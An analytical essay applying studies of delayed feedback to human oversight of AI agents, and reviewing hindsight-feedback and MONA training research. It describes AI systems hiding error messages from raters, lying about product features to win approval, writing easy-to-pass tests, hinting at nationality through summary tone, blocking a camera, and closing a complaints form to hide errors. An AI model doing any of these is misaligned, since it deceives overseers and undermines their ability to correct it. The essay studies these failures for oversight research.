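Evidence about job performance is much scarcer. Danner and colleagues (2011) asked 158 employees of various companies to run the Tailorshop, a simulated clothing firm, for twelve simulated months. Those who did better tended to get better ratings from their supervisors. This is the most direct sign that a microworld measures something useful at work, but supervisors rate people before seeing the long-term effects of their decisions, so a manager who raises output by skipping maintenance might be rated highly.

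A small literature examines individual differences in the beer game. *Unraveling Behavioral Ordering* reports that a decision maker's cognitive profile affects both her own costs and those of the whole supply chain. In *Individual Performance in the Beer Game*, Meyer and Purvanova found that personality predicted some of the undergraduates' ordering decisions, mostly for those playing wholesalers and distributors. Neither finding shows that someone who plays the game well would also manage a real warehouse well.

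### What carries over to work

Experienced people who play the same games also seem to neglect actions already under way, but the size of the losses in these games is a poor guide to losses in real firms. Warehouse managers usually have software that subtracts the goods on order before calculating a suggested order. The beer game removes that help to test what people do without it. Participants who lose ten times as much as a benchmark rule would show how badly unaided judgement can do, and a firm that relies on such a rule may avoid most of that loss.

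The laboratory results are therefore more likely to apply where nobody records pending effects. Examples include skipped maintenance, shortcuts in lending and missed diagnoses in emergency medicine. In each case the person sees an immediate benefit, such as higher output or a shorter queue, and the harm arrives later, often in another department.

Frequent job changes make this worse, because a manager's successor inherits results without knowing which decisions caused them. Such experience can make people more confident without making them more accurate, as it did with the typhoid physician.

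Firms could test the central claim directly. Many ordering systems already record the stock, the goods on order and the quantity a planner chose, including when she overrode the software. From these records, a researcher could estimate what share of the supply line each planner takes into account, as Sterman did for his players, and check whether planners with more years in the same job take more of it into account.

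## What the findings predict for people who oversee AI agents

None of the participants in these experiments oversaw an AI agent, so anything the results imply about overseers is an argument from analogy. The argument has three steps, all of them inferences:

- An overseer who approves an agent's actions one by one controls a system through the agent, so her task resembles the participants'.
- Delays and accumulation caused the participants' errors, and not something peculiar to laboratories.
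- The overseer's software and colleagues don't remove the difficulty, as ordering software does for many warehouse managers.

If each of the argument's three steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument would have only about a 50 per cent chance of being right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The evidence is best for the claim about delays and accumulation, because performance fell when experimenters changed only the strength of a feedback loop or the length of a delay. The claim about software and colleagues is the most doubtful, because overseers have tools that no participant had. The predictions below therefore concern the direction of overseers' errors, not their size.

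### 1,200 judgements without a result

Suppose an overseer approves 100 of an agent's actions a week and learns how each one turned out 12 weeks later. Meanwhile, the developer updates the agent every 4 weeks. Once she has worked for 12 weeks, the number of judgements still awaiting their result is always

approvals per week × weeks until the result = 100 × 12 = 1,200.

By the time she sees each result, the agent has also been updated three times. She approves the first version's actions in weeks 1 to 4 and gets the results in weeks 13 to 16, when she is overseeing the fourth version. The old results are still useful if later versions make the same mistakes, but she can't tell from those results whether they do.

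Suppose the agent uses a shortcut from week 1 that makes 5 of the 100 approved actions harmful each week, and the updates don't change this. She sees the first harm in week 13, watches for a few weeks to be sure, and stops approving the shortcut at the end of week 16.

| End of week | Harmful actions approved so far | Harm reported in the past four weeks | Harm still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
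| 16 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 24 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 28 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 32 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

She made the right decision in week 16, but her next three monthly reviews look exactly like the one that alarmed her.

Factories can have the same problem. The car parts division that Repenning and Sterman studied kept large stocks of half-finished parts, so a machine could make many defective parts before a later stage found the first one. The division cut its average production time from about fifteen days to less than one, and quality improved, although the programme also changed other things. By analogy, an overseer who learned the results of her judgements after 2 weeks would have only 200 pending, and half of the results would concern the version she was still overseeing.

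### Overseers will favour actions that look good at once

Long delays led people to favour quick returns in Rahmandad and Gary's service firm, as immediate rewards did in the two-button tasks. Gunawardena, Friesen and Kalayci (2025) found that most participants in an online experiment on building up skills also made short-sighted investments. The task involved no risk, so doubt about whether later rewards will arrive can't fully explain this.

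People may choose between an agent's proposals the way they choose between strategies for a firm, but this is an inference. If they do, an overseer will overrate quick fixes compared with thorough ones, and she will overrate them more the later their harm arrives.

Researchers could test this by showing overseers pairs of actions whose eventual results the researchers already know. The prediction would be wrong if overseers' ratings matched those results equally well whether the harm took one week or twelve to appear. If overseers merely preferred quick fixes, that wouldn't confirm the prediction, because a quick fix is sometimes the better choice, for instance if the shop will replace its software next month.

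### They will correct again before earlier corrections have worked

This prediction rests on the beer game, in which Sterman's players took account of only about a third of the beer they had on order. A correction to an agent seems similar to an order for beer, because the overseer has made it but can't see its effect yet.

In the example, the overseer could easily conclude in week 20 that her first correction had failed. If she responds to each bad review from week 16 to week 28 by halving the number of actions she approves, she will have gone from 100 approvals a week to about 6 before she sees any result of the first cut. She will then find almost no problems but also almost no work getting done, and will probably loosen the limits too far.

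Sterman estimated β, the share of pending actions that a person takes into account, from players' orders. Researchers could estimate it for overseers from records of their corrections. A β close to 1 would be evidence against the prediction, as would finding that overseers wait longer between corrections when results take longer to arrive.

The prediction applies to changes an overseer can judge only by late results, such as giving an agent more freedom or changing how developers train it. It doesn't apply when she tells an agent to leave the payment code alone, because she can see at its next step whether it obeys and has no delayed effects to keep track of.

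### They will overlook harm that builds up slowly

In the department store questions and Moxnes's fishery, many people misjudged a stock or let it run down. Overseers of AI agents are probably in a similar position, because they mostly see flows, such as this week's errors, and have to work out the stock themselves. If an agent leaves three more defects a week than the team repairs, the backlog grows by 156 in a year, even though each weekly report looks much like the last.

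Agents can also build up harm in ways that a count of defects would miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists several, including keeping and reusing mistaken information and gradually departing from a goal or plan. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor early error by an agent can lead to actions with serious effects later.

Researchers can test overseers' attention by planting known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this for detecting tired or inattentive reviewers. To test for blindness to slow harm, researchers could corrupt 40 customer records in a single step for one group of overseers and one record in each of 40 steps for another. The second group would have 40 chances to notice an error. If it caught the corruption at least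 as often as the first group, that would count against the prediction that overseers are more likely to miss slow harm than sudden harm.

### They will blame outside events for effects of their own instructions

Beer game players blamed customers for swings they had caused themselves, and the managers Repenning and Sterman studied tended to blame their staff for problems in the production system.

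Suppose an overseer tells an agent to close customer complaints faster, and the agent saves time by skipping checks. If failures start to rise two months later, just after an update, she may well blame the update and never reconsider her instruction.

The analogy is weaker here than for the beer game's other lessons. Customers in the game changed their orders only once, so players were wrong to blame them for the swings, but an agent changes with every update and is often at fault. The overseer also has a dated record of her own instructions, which makes it easier to trace a problem back to them if she thinks to check it.

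A fair test would need cases whose cause the researchers knew, half due to the overseer's instructions and half to an update. The results would not support the prediction if overseers wrongly blamed themselves as often as they wrongly blamed the update. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists attribution errors among its suggested measures, along with the delay before anyone detects a fault.

### Experience will raise their confidence more than their accuracy

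This prediction has the weakest support of the five. It rests mainly on Rahmandad and Gary's study, in which confidence in prior beliefs hurt managers when the simulated firm did not match those beliefs. But practice helped people who played the beer game repeatedly, and participants in Gunawardena and colleagues' study invested better and earned more as they repeated the task. Information about another participant's choices or earnings made little difference in that study.

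The participants who improved had finished each round before they began the next. This suggests that overseers won't learn as well, because they usually can't do this. In the example, an overseer always has 1,200 unfinished rounds, and the agent changes before she learns the results.

To test the prediction, researchers could ask overseers how sure they are each time they approve something. Suppose a new overseer is 80 per cent sure on average and right 75 per cent of the time, and a year later she is 95 per cent sure and right 78 per cent of the time. The gap between her confidence and her accuracy has grown from 5 points to 17. A gap that shrank or stayed the same would count against the prediction. Mitchell and colleagues already recommend that overseers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't sway them. Adding a probability to each note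 would provide the data.

Mitchell and colleagues expect experienced overseers to get worse for a different reason. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about factory automation, that operators lose their skills when a machine does the work and are then least prepared when they have to step in. On this account, overseers' accuracy would fall even if every result arrived the next morning. Faster results should help if delay is the cause, and regular practice at doing the work unaided should help if the cause is lost skill. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 36 people in which overseers were confident while missing hidden defects, a finding that fits both explanations.

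### Where overseers are better placed than the participants

Some overseers can both try out a decision first and take it back later, while participants in the experiments could do neither. Qi and colleagues describe components for an agent system that include detailed logs, a simulator that forecasts a plan's consequences, and a way to undo actions.

With a simulator, the shop's overseer could avoid deciding approvals by coin toss for sixteen weeks. She could approve the quick fix in one copy of the shop's system and the thorough fix in another, then run both through eight simulated weeks. The thorough fix would come out 8 points ahead, and she might have her answer in an afternoon.

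She could also use copies to check a sample of her approvals. In the harmful shortcut example, suppose she picks 20 of each week's 100 approvals at random and simulates their consequences. If the simulation always reveals the harm, she has a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful action in the first week and a 90 per cent chance by the second. Without these checks, she would have to wait until week 13. If the simulation reveals the harm only half the time, her chance in the first week is about 41 per cent.

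These figures depend on how closely the copy resembles the real system, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a simulated world may not match the real one. A copy of the shop without customers would never show that parcels were going to the wrong addresses. Simulation is least useful for harms the overseer hasn't thought of, because nobody will have built them into the copy.

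Having more time probably helps an overseer less than it seems, because people did badly in Sterman's investment experiment even with no time limit. Reading logs carefully also takes a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy on their own differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that the cost of oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own. Employers may therefore not pay for the time and careful reading that could in principle help an overseer.

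Many current agents also do shorter jobs than those in the example. Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked at 86 systems in use across 26 fields and found that 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Ten steps are much easier to follow than a thousand, but following them doesn't make their consequences easier to foresee. An agent can remove a check on customers' addresses in one step, and the harm will still take weeks to appear.

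### Where overseers are worse placed

Participants controlled a small system whose rules they knew or could partly work out, but an overseer may have to approve work she couldn't do herself. Mitchell and colleagues note that even experienced people rely too much on AI just outside their own field, as when a developer uses an agent to write in a programming language new to her.

She also sees only part of what the agent does. Its reasoning, plans and tool use are spread across long records that it produces faster than she can read, and some of this information may change or disappear. Unlike beer game players, she may have to approve hundreds of requests a day, and she may stop paying close attention as a result, a problem known as approval fatigue.

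Some mistakes also can't be undone. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work against an agent that takes irreversible actions. The shop's overseer can restore an old version of the customer records, but she can't recall the parcels already sent. An agent may even act before it asks for permission, which makes the request "notification rather than control", as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* puts it.

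The largest difference is that an agent, unlike a forest fire, may learn what pleases the overseer. If developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it may learn to write confident, simple summaries that a tired overseer will accept. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the agent can then exploit the human rater. In their position paper, they call this a potential feedback loop, so it is a hypothesis about training, not a finding. If it is right, it would make the errors predicted here worse. An overseer who prefers quick fixes would get an agent that offers more of them, and their delayed harm would grow.

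One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a person evaluates what a search engine finds but has to authorise an agent's actions while its plan is under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The comparison is reasonable for the parts of the job that give prompt results, such as spotting a wrong file name. Overseers may also adapt to delayed effects, as the practised beer game players did, if they can work with one version of an agent long enough to see how its actions turn out.

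### Judging each step or waiting for the outcome

Developers face a similar delay when they train agents. A training method that spreads one reward evenly over dozens of actions rewards or penalises steps that had nothing to do with the result. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents in *The Horizon Gap* and found that a single verdict at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer. They also found that researchers increasingly respond by assigning credit to parts of a run or judging individual steps.

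In mathematics, Lightman and colleagues found that rating every step of a solution worked significantly better than rating only the answer, but needed 800,000 human ratings. A proof step is right or wrong when it is written, but whether an agent should drop a slow check depends on what happens weeks later, so a person who rates that step has to forecast. Judging individual steps can therefore solve the developer's credit assignment problem by giving the overseer the kind of task that participants in the experiments did badly.

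*MONA* (2025) nevertheless proposes training agents on such forecasts. The reward for each action combines its immediate result with the overseer's estimate of how much it improved the prospects for the rest of the task. Later results don't affect the reward. The agent is therefore likely to learn to influence the future only in ways that make sense to the overseer, even if it can work out plans she wouldn't understand. This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that nobody intended. The overseer may still reward a single bad step, but *MONA* treats that problem as easier to deal with.

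The experiments don't contradict this argument, because it concerns a different mistake. If an agent is trained on an overseer's forecasts and she underrates thorough fixes, it will make too many quick ones, but she may notice when the results arrive. If developers train the agent on outcomes instead, it may learn to make the outcomes look good, and she may never notice. But an agent trained on her forecasts will also repeat any slow harm she fails to foresee, because she will keep approving the steps that cause it.

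## Training AI on ratings given before the outcome is known

The standard way to train a model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. The usual formula is

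chance that a rater prefers A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

If answer A scores 1 point more than answer B, raters should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The scores reflect only what raters could tell when they chose, so an answer that pleases them today gets a high score even if it harms them next month.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* lists raters' ability to recognise good performance among the strong assumptions of RLHF. Developers seldom show that they have checked this. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most descriptions of methods did not report how often raters agreed. Agreement rates wouldn't reveal a shared blind spot, because raters who all overlook the same delay will agree with one another.

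### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters may not even know what has already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose raters give −1 to an installation that visibly failed and 0 to one where they know nothing went wrong. When they see a log with no errors, they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure, so they rate it −0.1. Training then teaches the assistant to hide failures, because a hidden failure gets −0.1 instead of −1.

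Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as the amount by which an action looks better to the rater than it is, which is 0.9 here. They prove that if the behaviour with the highest ratings isn't the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation increases the overestimation error. In overjustification, the assistant does a worse job in order to make a good impression, for example by cluttering its output with long logs. The proof assumes that raters choose sensibly given what they believe, apart from some randomness. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect problems at least as bad with real raters.

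### Foresight value and hindsight value

A shopper may read everything a chatbot tells her and still not know whether the television will suit her. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this gap between a rating and its outcome. Simplified, their two central quantities are

foresight value = sum over all possible states s of b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = sum over all possible states s of P(s) × U(s).

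U(s) is how well the customer's decision turns out if the world is in state s. In foresight value, b(s) is the probability she assigns to that state after the conversation. In hindsight value, P(s) is the probability from a world model, an AI model that simulates outcomes without seeing the conversation.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable set is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If a chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing, and both the foresight value (what she expects when she rates the chatbot) and the hindsight value (based on the simulated outcome) are 0. If it falsely says that the cheapest set has 8K, she is 95 per cent sure that it does and buys it. The foresight value is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so training on immediate ratings rewards the lie. The hindsight value is −1 if the simulation uses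 the set's true resolution.

A mediocre simulator may be good enough to reward honesty. If it gives the television a 30 per cent chance of having 8K, the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and an honest chatbot still scores higher. Liang and colleagues stress that the chatbot has no reason to try to change the simulator's errors, because talking to the customer doesn't affect them. But it can benefit from them. If the simulator wrongly gives a 60 per cent chance, the value is +0.2, and a chatbot that talks the customer into buying scores higher than an honest one.

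The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, the error in comparing two ways of behaving is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ sets how much future rewards count. With weekly steps and γ at 0.9, it takes about 50 weeks for this limit to fall to 5 per cent of the range of rewards. In the example of the shop's software, a simulation that ended after two weeks would still favour the quick fix by 4 points.

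### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, used as chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation concerned three options, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbot could see the features, some of which were unspecified, and the customer had to ask about them. For each setting, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons and set aside 1,200 further cases for testing.

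These training ratings came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. The model played the customer, bought an item and judged which of two shops had served it better. In the hindsight version, it learned whether the item met its requirement before it judged the shops.

The researchers scored each purchase for true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For a customer who needs 8K, buying a suitable television for $1,860 when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

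The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction converted to the same scale from −1 to 1. Of the two training methods, PPO uses a reward model and DPO learns directly from the comparisons.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings with the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
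| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Satisfaction rose during training with both kinds of rating, but true utility rose only with hindsight ratings and fell with immediate ones. Satisfaction ended far lower with hindsight ratings than with immediate ones. The chatbots trained on hindsight ratings reached a true utility of 0.18, which is modest, since a customer who walks out of the shop scores 0. Chatbots trained on immediate ratings left customers much worse off than if they had walked out.

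The hindsight covered only what the customer bought. In one case, a customer needed adjustable racks, and two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight told her that only the $950 one did, and she bought it. The outcome looked fine because she never learned that the cheaper one had them too. Like the simulated plant manager, she got no feedback about the payoff she had missed.

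### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Each person was given one of ten scenarios, rated the chatbot after deciding, and rated it again after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
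| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, so those ratings would not have helped a developer choose between them.

The results are less certain than a sample of 200 participants would suggest. The chatbots' replies were written in advance, so the 100 people in each group saw replies for only ten scenarios, yet the statistical tests appear to treat all these people as independent. However, the hindsight version did consistently better across the scenarios. Participants were also following an assigned requirement and spent none of their own money.

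In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the language model's preference matched the majority's every time. Ten matches are limited evidence, because a judge that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match all ten about 6 per cent of the time.

The consultations were also short, and the outcome was usually just whether the item had the feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complex, multi-stage situations.

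### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Later work by some of the same researchers examined what immediate ratings had taught these models. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues controlled what the chatbot knew about the cheapest item, and recorded how often it claimed that the item had the feature the customer wanted:

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
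|---|---|---|
| The item has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases are equally common, as in this test, about 73 per cent of the chatbot's claims that the item had the feature were correct and supported by its information before training. After training, about 39 per cent were. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They concluded that it hadn't become much more confused about the truth, but its claims depended less on the truth. This study reused the trained models from the first one, so it helps explain the earlier result more than it independently confirms it.

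Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more approval than average. Some users later regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted for them.

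Training on immediate ratings would reinforce this pattern, but the evidence is indirect. Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't see how a user's decision turned out, and they note that some people may simply like to defer to an adviser.

### Hindsight for agents

Several methods from 2026 use hindsight to assign credit to individual actions in long agent runs. In *RELACE* (2026), the model that took the actions scores each one twice after the run, once in its original context and once with the final outcome added. The change in score is meant to show how closely the action is linked to that outcome. The analyser in *HINT-SD* (2026) picks out the steps that went wrong and writes a correction for each. In one example, it found a missing Spotify access token at turn 14 and an undefined variable at turn 15.

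Judging an agent in hindsight can also be unfair. If a customer changes her order on Tuesday, the agent wasn't wrong to follow the old one on Monday. *AdviSD* (2026), which trains an AI adviser with hindsight reviews, therefore tells the reviewing model not to bring later facts into earlier advice. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a method that tries out an action, shows a teacher model what happened and then reverses the changes, so the teacher has information that the agent being trained didn't have when it chose.

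In all these methods, the feedback arrives by the end of the run. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) gets feedback even sooner, from the user's next reply or the next tool result. It instructs the rating model to treat a tool result without errors as a sign that the action was generally appropriate. The shop's agent would meet this standard when it dropped the address check, because the tests would finish without errors and the parcels wouldn't go astray until weeks later. This kind of hindsight feedback therefore misses slow harm, just as an immediate rating does.

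### Approval without results

With longer hindsight, an agent may learn to fake good results. Researchers at Google DeepMind designed MONA, which trains agents on an overseer's forecasts, to prevent this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses actions to maximise

reward now + all later rewards,

while under MONA it maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval of this step.

Training on ratings given before the outcome is known differs from process supervision alone, which rewards good steps as well as, or instead of, good results. Process supervision gives an agent more frequent feedback and may be harder to cheat, but *Proof-of-Use* (2025) warns that models can learn to fool whatever monitors their steps. *MONA* adds that if later rewards still count towards earlier steps, the agent will look for steps that both seem good and set up a high reward later.

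The researchers gave a language model a coding task with this weakness. The model first wrote tests, which a judge scored for correctness but not for thoroughness, and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

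In another task, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, it described the same finances more critically if the applicant was English than if she was Welsh.

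The researchers then had a frozen model read each summary and make the decision, and they used the outcome in place of the earlier approval. The hints came back, even though the model being trained was still optimising only one step. *MONA* cites this as a concrete problem with hindsight feedback, and argues that for future superhuman models it will be safer to keep foresight ratings and correct their errors in other ways.

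The experiment is weaker evidence against RLHS than it may appear. The loan result was deliberately a bad measure, because it rewarded using nationality. In the television example, the outcome was what the customer wanted, so a chatbot that steers her towards it is doing its job.

### How good the approval has to be

*MONA* proves that an agent will behave optimally if the approval for each step equals the value a perfect expert could still achieve afterward. If the approval instead equals the value an ordinary expert could expect to achieve, the agent will do at least as well as one that copies that expert. These guarantees don't cover an overseer who leaves out the consequences in weeks 3 to 8.

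One experiment tested inaccurate approval in a small grid world, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two for twice the reward. Even with a lot of random noise in the approval, the agent did the task well without blocking the camera in at least one setting. But an overseer who neglects delays overrates quick fixes every time, and more ratings won't average out that error. The approval in the coding task consistently ignored how thorough the tests were, but it didn't favour poor tests over thorough ones.

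Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to replace perfect approval in the grid world with approval learned from examples. In the original data, an agent trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of runs, while one trained with MONA never did and completed the task as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of runs.

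Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. His runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and he tried most settings only once. The result shows that imperfect approval can make an agent useless after short training, but not whether longer training would make it useful or teach it to cheat.

### When each method should win

Suppose the shop's agent has a third option besides the quick and thorough fixes, which is to make the quick fix and also close the online complaints form. Closing the form hides the errors the quick fix leaves behind, along with the shop's ordinary complaints, and so adds 1 point a week to the recorded results in weeks 3 to 8.

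| Action | True value over eight weeks | Overseer's rating on the day | Recorded value after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | −3 | +3 | −3 |
| Thorough fix | +5 | −1 | +5 |
| Quick fix and closed form | −3 at best | Rejects it | +9 |

The agent would learn to make quick fixes if trained on the overseer's ratings, and to close the form if trained on recorded results. She could get the thorough fix by rejecting any step she recognises as tampering, then scoring the rest by their results. But this works only while she can recognise tampering, which is harder when it is a slightly colder tone in a loan summary than when it is a closed form.

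Ratings given in hindsight should work better when people are bad at predicting the outcome and the agent can't influence how anyone measures it. Shopping advice is a good example, because a chatbot can't change a television's resolution. Approval given in advance should work better when the agent can influence the measurement and each step is small enough for the overseer to judge. In software maintenance, harm appears slowly, which makes it hard to predict, and the agent may control some of the records that would reveal it. Neither *RLHS* nor *MONA* tested a task like that.

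A simulator that the agent can't alter would reduce the conflict between the two proposals. *MONA* accepts that simulated results give an agent no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out, but considers this much weaker protection than an overseer's own forecast. It doesn't recommend its method for today's systems, where developers can probably still detect and correct cheating. For now, the proposals conflict less than they seem to, because RLHS addresses a fault in existing chatbots and MONA prepares for agents whose plans people can't follow.

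Overseers might also use past outcomes to get better at predicting the effects of new actions. *MONA* allows approval to be slow and expensive, and even to come from a prediction market or a research project, as long as it doesn't depend on the outcome of the agent's action. An overseer could study finished jobs in other shops, learn that quick fixes tend to cause errors from the third week, and then rate new fixes without waiting for their results. If an earlier version of the same agent did those jobs, however, she would need to check that it hadn't tampered with the records.

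## Studies of people and AI judges reviewing long agent runs

A direct test of the predictions about overseers would record a person's judgment of an agent's action on the day and compare it with the action's consequences months later. Researchers don't seem to have published such a test, but they have done each half separately. Some have followed AI-written code to see how well others can build on it, and some have measured how well people or AI models judge work as soon as it is finished.

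### One hand-over between developers

Code written with an AI model's help may work at first and still be hard for the next person to change. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 people, 95 per cent of them professional developers. First, 39 people added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant, and 37 did so without one. Then 75 new people each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

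The people who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95 per cent range ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The extended programs scored almost the same on an automatic measure of how easy code is to understand (8.49 and 8.44 out of 10).

Borg and colleagues looked for a delayed effect and found no clear harm, but they can't rule out a moderate slowdown of 38 minutes, or about a fifth. Only a third of the people they assigned to the second stage finished it, and those who found the code hardest may have given up.

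One hand-over is also too short to reveal harm that builds up. Suppose each AI-assisted change made the next one take 2 per cent longer. Nobody would notice after one change, but after 30 the same work would take about 80 per cent longer (1.02³⁰ = 1.81).

The experiment took place in late 2024, and no participant handed the whole first task to an agent. Its result applies to developers who used AI as an assistant, which is different from approving an agent's work.

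### Agents that build on other agents' code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, took real software projects, each with a known problem to solve, removed the bodies of the relevant functions, and had an agent write new ones. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests for the original functions and hadn't already solved the problem. An agent then tried to solve the problem twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the agent's.

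They did this with four models and 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks. These are the success rates on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark with the largest edits:

| Model | Starting from human code | Starting from agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 39.8% |
| GLM 4.7 | 45.2% | 32.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.6% | 36.7% |

Agents did worse when they started from agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. In 454 cases, agents found a solution from only one of the two starting points, which was the human code in 64 per cent of those cases. The average loss from starting with agent code was about 4 percentage points for fixing bugs and 8 for reorganising code.

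Standard measures of code quality, such as how many paths run through a function, mostly didn't explain the difference. The clearest signs of trouble were small changes in how the code checked its input and handled errors. The shop's agent made this kind of change when it dropped the slow check on customers' addresses.

Both versions passed the same tests at the first step, so a reviewer relying on those tests would have approved either. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

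The harm in this experiment is delayed until the next change, but Patel and colleagues followed it for only one further step. Agents took that step, and people might do better or worse. Another possible explanation is that the models had seen the human versions of this public code in training, which would have given the human code an advantage.

### Faster months and lasting complexity

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied what happens over a longer period when open-source projects adopt Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that can change many files at once. They compared 806 projects that had added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't, and followed both groups until August 2025.

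The study compares changes in projects that adopted Cursor with changes in similar projects that did not. If code complexity rose 50 per cent in the adopting projects and 10 per cent in the others, the estimated effect of Cursor would be only the extra growth. This estimate assumes that both groups would have followed similar trends without Cursor, and their records before adoption fit this assumption.

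In the first month, adopters made 55 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) than they otherwise would have, and in the second month 15 per cent more. After that the gain disappeared. The average effects over the whole period were:

| Measure | Change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (could be chance) |
| Lines of code added | +29% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% |
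| Complexity of the code | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (could be chance) |

The extra warnings and complexity remained after the speed gain disappeared. A project leader who judged Cursor at the end of the first month would have seen its main benefit but little of its harm.

Complexity may have slowed these projects, as skipped maintenance slowed the factory with the capability trap, but it probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown. He and colleagues found that projects with more complex code added less new code in the following month. Complexity would have had to more than triple to cancel Cursor's benefit, but it rose by 42 per cent. The coefficient in their statistical table implies that a rise of this size would cut new code by only about 22 per cent.

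They think many developers also lost interest after the first excitement and used Cursor less. In months when developers were still changing their Cursor settings, the speed gain persisted. The quick rise and fall may therefore reflect developers dropping Cursor as much as delayed harm from using it.

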